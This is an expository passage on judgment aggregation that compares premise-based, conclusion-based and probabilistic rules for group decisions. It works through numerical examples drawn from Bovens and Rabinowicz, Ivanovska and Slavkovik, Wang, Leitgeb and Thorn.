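Under the premise-based procedure, the group takes a majority vote on each premise and infers the conclusion. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) notes that the answers are complete only if the premises settle every conclusion. Under the conclusion-based procedure, members vote only on the conclusion, and the group has no view on the premises. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that when the conclusion is "p and q", a conclusion-based yes implies a premise-based yes, because a majority that accepts both premises is also a majority for each. The two procedures therefore differ only when the premise-based one gives yes and the conclusion-based one gives no.

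Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, a short version of *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006), compare their accuracy with Condorcet's model. Each member is right about each premise with probability c, independently of the other members and of the other premise. Let M be the probability that a majority is right about one premise. The premise-based procedure is then right with probability

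- M² if both premises are true,
- 1 − M(1 − M) if exactly one is true,
- 1 − (1 − M)² if neither is true.

A single member's verdict follows the same formulas with c in place of M, and the conclusion-based procedure takes a majority of those verdicts. With c = 0.7, the chances of a correct verdict are:

| What is true | 3 members, premises | 3 members, conclusion | 11 members, premises | 11 members, conclusion |
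|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 61% | 49% | 85% | 47% |
| Exactly one | 83% | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| All cases, each premise true half the time | 81% | 81% | 92% | 86% |

The conclusion-based procedure does well on false conclusions partly because members can be right by mistake. If the contract is valid but there was no breach, a judge who believes there was a breach but no contract is wrong on both premises and still votes correctly. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also calculate how often a group reaches the right verdict without an error on the way. The first row gives these probabilities, whatever the truth is, and the premise-based procedure always scores higher on this measure. In very large groups, if c lies between 0.5 and about 0.71, the premise-based procedure is almost always right for the right reasons, while the conclusion-based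 one almost never is.

If only the verdict matters, the conclusion-based procedure can be better in small groups, with less competent members, or when the premises are seldom true. With three members, c = 0.7 and each premise true 20 per cent of the time, it is right in 93 per cent of cases, against 90 for the premise-based procedure. This is mostly because it produces fewer yes verdicts, and always answering no would be right in 96 per cent of cases. The group could instead turn the vote on each premise into a probability, multiply the two and apply a single threshold to the result. A unanimous vote for a premise would give 0.76 and a two-to-one vote 0.37, so the verdict would be yes only if the group voted unanimously for both premises. This method is also right in about 96 per cent of cases.

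*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) uses the same model but allows the two errors to have different weights. It compares cases where both premises are true with cases where exactly one is true, which make a false yes most likely. If the errors are equally bad, the premise-based procedure is better for every odd group of three or more whose members do better than chance. With three members, it remains better if a false yes is less than c/(1 − c) times as bad as a false no, which is 2.3 times at c = 0.7. With eleven members, the limit at the same c is about 6.6 times.

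They also propose an intermediate rule, called path-by-path, which accepts the conclusion if the members who accept both premises outnumber those who reject p and also outnumber those who reject q. Suppose three of seven members accept both premises, two accept only p and two accept only q. The conclusion-based vote fails by three to four, but path-by-path accepts the conclusion because only two members reject p and only two reject q.

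The premise-based procedure gives up propositionwise decisions, since the answer on liability depends on votes about other statements. One drawback is that a judge can manipulate the verdict. In the original court, the second judge could overturn the "liable" verdict by voting against a contract they believe valid. They would have no such opportunity if the court voted directly on liability.

Another drawback of the premise-based procedure is that its result depends on which statements count as premises. Suppose a contract can be written or oral, and a breach can be a late delivery or faulty goods. One judge accepts a written contract and a late delivery, another accepts an oral contract and faulty goods, and the third accepts none of these. If the court votes on the four detailed statements, each fails by one to two and the defendant is not liable. If it votes on whether there was a contract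 of either kind and a breach of either kind, both pass by two to one and the defendant is liable. Bovens and Rabinowicz call this problem instability. The conclusion-based procedure avoids it.

### Choosing all the answers together

Some agendas have no natural premises. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (Ivanovska and Slavkovik, 2019) adapts several rules from judgement aggregation to take probabilities and return yes-or-no answers to every question. In one example, a traveller collects probabilities about a hotel from six websites. The traveller counts the hotel as good value if it costs at most 80 euros or offers a unique experience, and will accept a recommendation if and only if the hotel is good value and well located. The sites' average probabilities are 0.57 for a good location, 0.68 for a unique experience and 0.55 for a recommendation. All six sites give the price as certain.

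Their quota rule gives each statement the highest probability that at least a fixed number of agents reach or exceed, and then applies a threshold. They prove that the result is the same if each agent applies the threshold first and the group counts answers against that quota. But the rule still judges each statement separately, so its decisions can contradict each other. With a quota of three and a threshold of 0.6, the traveller accepts the low price, the good location and "not recommended", although the first two together imply a recommendation.

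The other rules look only at consistent sets of answers or build one up:

- **Highest total.** For each consistent set, the group adds the probabilities that all agents give to the answers in it, and it picks the set with the largest sum. For the hotel, answering yes throughout scores 16.8. The runner-up, with a bad location and no recommendation, scores 15.4.
- **Sequential average.** The group ranks all answers by average probability and accepts them from the top, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. The order here is price, unique experience, location, recommendation, and all four fit together.
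- **Smallest distance.** The group writes each answer as 1 or 0, measures how far each consistent set lies from each agent's probabilities, and picks the set with the smallest sum of distances.
- **Most likely prime implicant.** A prime implicant is a set of answers that settles all the others and from which none can be left out. The group picks the one with the highest sum of average probabilities and infers the rest. For the hotel it consists of price, unique experience and location. This is a premise-based procedure in which the opinions determine the premises.

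All four recommend the hotel. In the court with p and q at 0.6, all four reject liability, but they also have to reject a premise. Under the highest total, "contract, breach, liable" scores 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.56 per judge, while "contract, no breach, not liable" scores 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.64 = 1.64. "No contract, breach, not liable" also scores 1.64, so the court must break the tie and deny a premise that every judge considers more likely than not.

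These rules are consistent because they give up propositionwise decisions. Ivanovska and Slavkovik show that the usual impossibility theorem carries over to probabilities if a group requires such decisions. However, under these rules, adding a question can change the answer to an old one. Suppose the judges put the contract at 0.64 and the breach at 0.66, so that liability stands at 0.42. Under the highest total, "contract, breach, liable" wins with 1.72 against 1.60 for "no contract, breach, not liable". Then a second claim arises under the same contract, with another independent breach at 0.66. Accepting the contract and both claims scores 2.80, while rejecting the contract and accepting both breaches scores 2.84. The court now finds that there was no contract, although nobody's opinion about it has changed. The sequential rule accepts the contract and liability in both cases, but it accepts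 liability at a probability of only 0.42.

The sequential rule also keeps every answer that all agents are certain of, as long as those answers are consistent with one another. The prime-implicant rule can drop such an answer if it lies outside the chosen set, and Ivanovska and Slavkovik expect that the distance rule can do the same on large agendas. Computation is another drawback, because twenty logically independent questions already allow about a million consistent sets of answers.

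### Leaving questions open

A court at 0.6 on each premise would do better to leave some questions unanswered than to deny a premise by tossing a coin. Wang, partly in joint work with Chisu Kim, develops rules that allow this. The group keeps some of the possible worlds, which here are the four combinations of truth values for p and q, and accepts exactly the statements that are true in every world it keeps. Its answers are always consistent and deductively closed, but they need not be complete.

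To choose which worlds to keep, the group represents each candidate set by a probability spread evenly over its worlds. It then picks the set whose even spread is closest to the group's actual probabilities. If the group measures closeness by squared distance, the choice is also the most accurate one the group can expect to make. For squared distance and a wider family called Bregman divergences, the set nearest to the group's probabilities is also the set with the smallest expected distance from the true world. With k worlds kept, the squared distance from the truth is

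1 − 1/k if the true world is among them, and 1 + 1/k if it is not.

This penalty is smaller when a group correctly narrows things down. Suppose the merged opinion gives a probability of 0.8 for the contract and 0.6 for the breach, with the two still independent.

| Worlds kept | Their probability | Expected penalty | What the court accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and breach | 0.48 | 1.04 | Contract, breach, liability |
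| Contract, with or without breach | 0.80 | 0.70 | Contract |
| All except "neither" | 0.92 | 0.72 | At least one of the two |
| All four | 1.00 | 0.75 | Nothing |

The court accepts the contract and gives no answer on breach or liability. With both premises at 0.6, keeping all four worlds has the lowest penalty, so the court answers none of the questions. With both at 0.9, it accepts contract, breach and liability. The rule never keeps a set with a probability below one half, because keeping all the worlds would then have a lower penalty.

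The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, summarised in Thorn's *The Joint Aggregation of Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* (2018), reaches similar answers with a threshold. A statement is stable if its probability stays above one half after the agent learns anything that is compatible with it and has a positive probability. If there are finitely many worlds and the statement is not certain, it is stable exactly when the least probable world in which it is true is more probable than all the worlds in which it is false put together. Leitgeb proved that if an agent's beliefs are consistent and closed, and the agent believes exactly the statements whose probability is above some threshold, then the strongest statement the agent believes is stable.

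The threshold depends on the probabilities. In the court that gives contract a probability of 0.8 and breach 0.6, the four possible worlds have probabilities 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. "There was a contract" is stable, since the less probable of the two worlds where it is true (0.32) is still more probable than the two worlds where it is false combined (0.20). "Contract and breach" is not stable, since the one world where it is true (0.48) is less probable than the other three combined (0.52). The court can therefore use a threshold of 0.8 and accept only the contract. In a fair lottery, only certain statements are stable, so the agent doesn't believe of any ticket that it will lose, and the paradox does not arise.

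The stability rule has no fixed threshold, so its decisions are not propositionwise, but a group using it never accepts a statement without also accepting every more probable one in the same context. Its drawback is that the result can depend on how finely the group divides the possibilities. Suppose the court also records whether the parties signed on an even or an odd date, with equal chances and no bearing on anything else. Each world splits in two. The less probable worlds with a contract now have probability 0.16 each, which is below the 0.20 for "no contract", so the contract is no longer stable. The court can then accept only what is certain.

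Wang's squared-distance rule still accepts the contract after this irrelevant split, but not after every split. If the court divides only the world with a contract and no breach into two equally likely versions, such as delivery on time and delivery within an agreed grace period, keeping every world with a contract has an expected penalty of 0.80, while keeping all worlds except "neither" has 0.79. The court then stops accepting the contract, although the contract's probability is still 0.8. Thorn reports that Leitgeb himself regards this kind of sensitivity as a significant drawback.

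Both methods are easy to compute once the group has a probability for every world. It can sort the worlds by probability and compare sets that contain the most probable ones. Getting those probabilities is harder because members would have to supply them for every combination of answers.

### When the two routes agree

Judges can also apply such a rule themselves before the group combines their beliefs. Wang proves that if each judge works out the expected penalty for every set of worlds and the group averages these penalties, it always makes the same choice as it would by using a linear pool with the same weights and then the expected-accuracy rule. Each expected penalty is 1 + (1 − 2P)/k, where P is the probability of the worlds kept, so averaging the penalties gives the same result as averaging the probabilities first and then calculating the penalty. This agreement is limited, because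 each judge reports a number for every set of worlds and makes no yes-or-no judgments.

The logarithmic pool can overturn even a unanimous verdict under squared distance. For example, suppose one member gives three possible worlds probabilities of 0.5, 0.335 and 0.165, and another gives them 0.335, 0.5 and 0.165. Under the squared-distance rule, each member rules out the third world. The logarithmic pool raises its probability to about 0.168, just enough for the group to keep it, while a linear pool leaves it at 0.165 and rules it out. Wang shows that the logarithmic pool agrees with the direct route under a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the rule based on that version doesn't maximise expected accuracy under any way of scoring accuracy, so a group has to choose which property it wants.

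Thorn also asks that the group's beliefs fit its probabilities. In his set-up, each member has both probabilities and a set of yes-or-no beliefs that fit them, and the group merges both. He assumes that beliefs are consistent and closed, and that the merging treats all members and all worlds alike.

Thorn proves that no such procedure works if everyone, including the group, must use the same fixed threshold between 0.5 and 1. An example with four detectives and four suspects shows why. Each detective is 94 per cent sure that a different suspect is guilty and gives the other three 2 per cent each. With a threshold of 0.7, every detective has a consistent view. If the group treats everyone equally, it gives each suspect a 0.25 probability of guilt and a 0.75 probability of innocence. Since 0.75 is above the threshold, the group would have to believe that each suspect is innocent, though it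 is certain that one of them is guilty.

The requirement can be met if thresholds may vary and every agent, including the group, believes as much as stability allows. Thorn proves that any way of merging beliefs that treats all members alike and all worlds alike is then compatible with some way of merging probabilities. This still holds if the group must also adopt any certainties that all members share and find one world at least as probable as another whenever every member does. The proof merges the beliefs first and then spreads the group's probability evenly over the worlds those beliefs leave open. This makes the group's beliefs and probabilities fit, but the probabilities no longer reflect how sure anyone was.

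The linear pool cannot meet the same requirement. Suppose one member gives a statement a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.01. The first believes the statement, the second believes its negation, and equal treatment leaves the group undecided. The group's probability must then be exactly 0.5, because a group that believes as much as it can would take a side at any other value. A linear pool reaches 0.5 only if the first member has a weight of 0.98. With opinions of 0.99 and 0.49, the second member needs that weight, so no fixed weights work for both pairs. The logarithmic pool fails on the same two pairs. Counting votes and merging opinions conflict here because the first pair's votes are tied at one each, while the plain average of their probabilities is 0.26.

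Making a group's beliefs fit its probabilities also conflicts with updating on new evidence. Suppose one member gives three worlds probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.01, 0.09 and 0.9. Both rule out the second world, so the group should too, and for its beliefs to fit its probabilities, it must give the first world a higher probability than the second. Both members then learn that the third world is not the actual one. The first member still believes in the first world, but the second member now gives the second world a probability of 0.9. Merging their new opinions gives the two remaining worlds about 0.5 each and leaves the group undecided, whereas updating the group's earlier opinion makes it believe in the first world.
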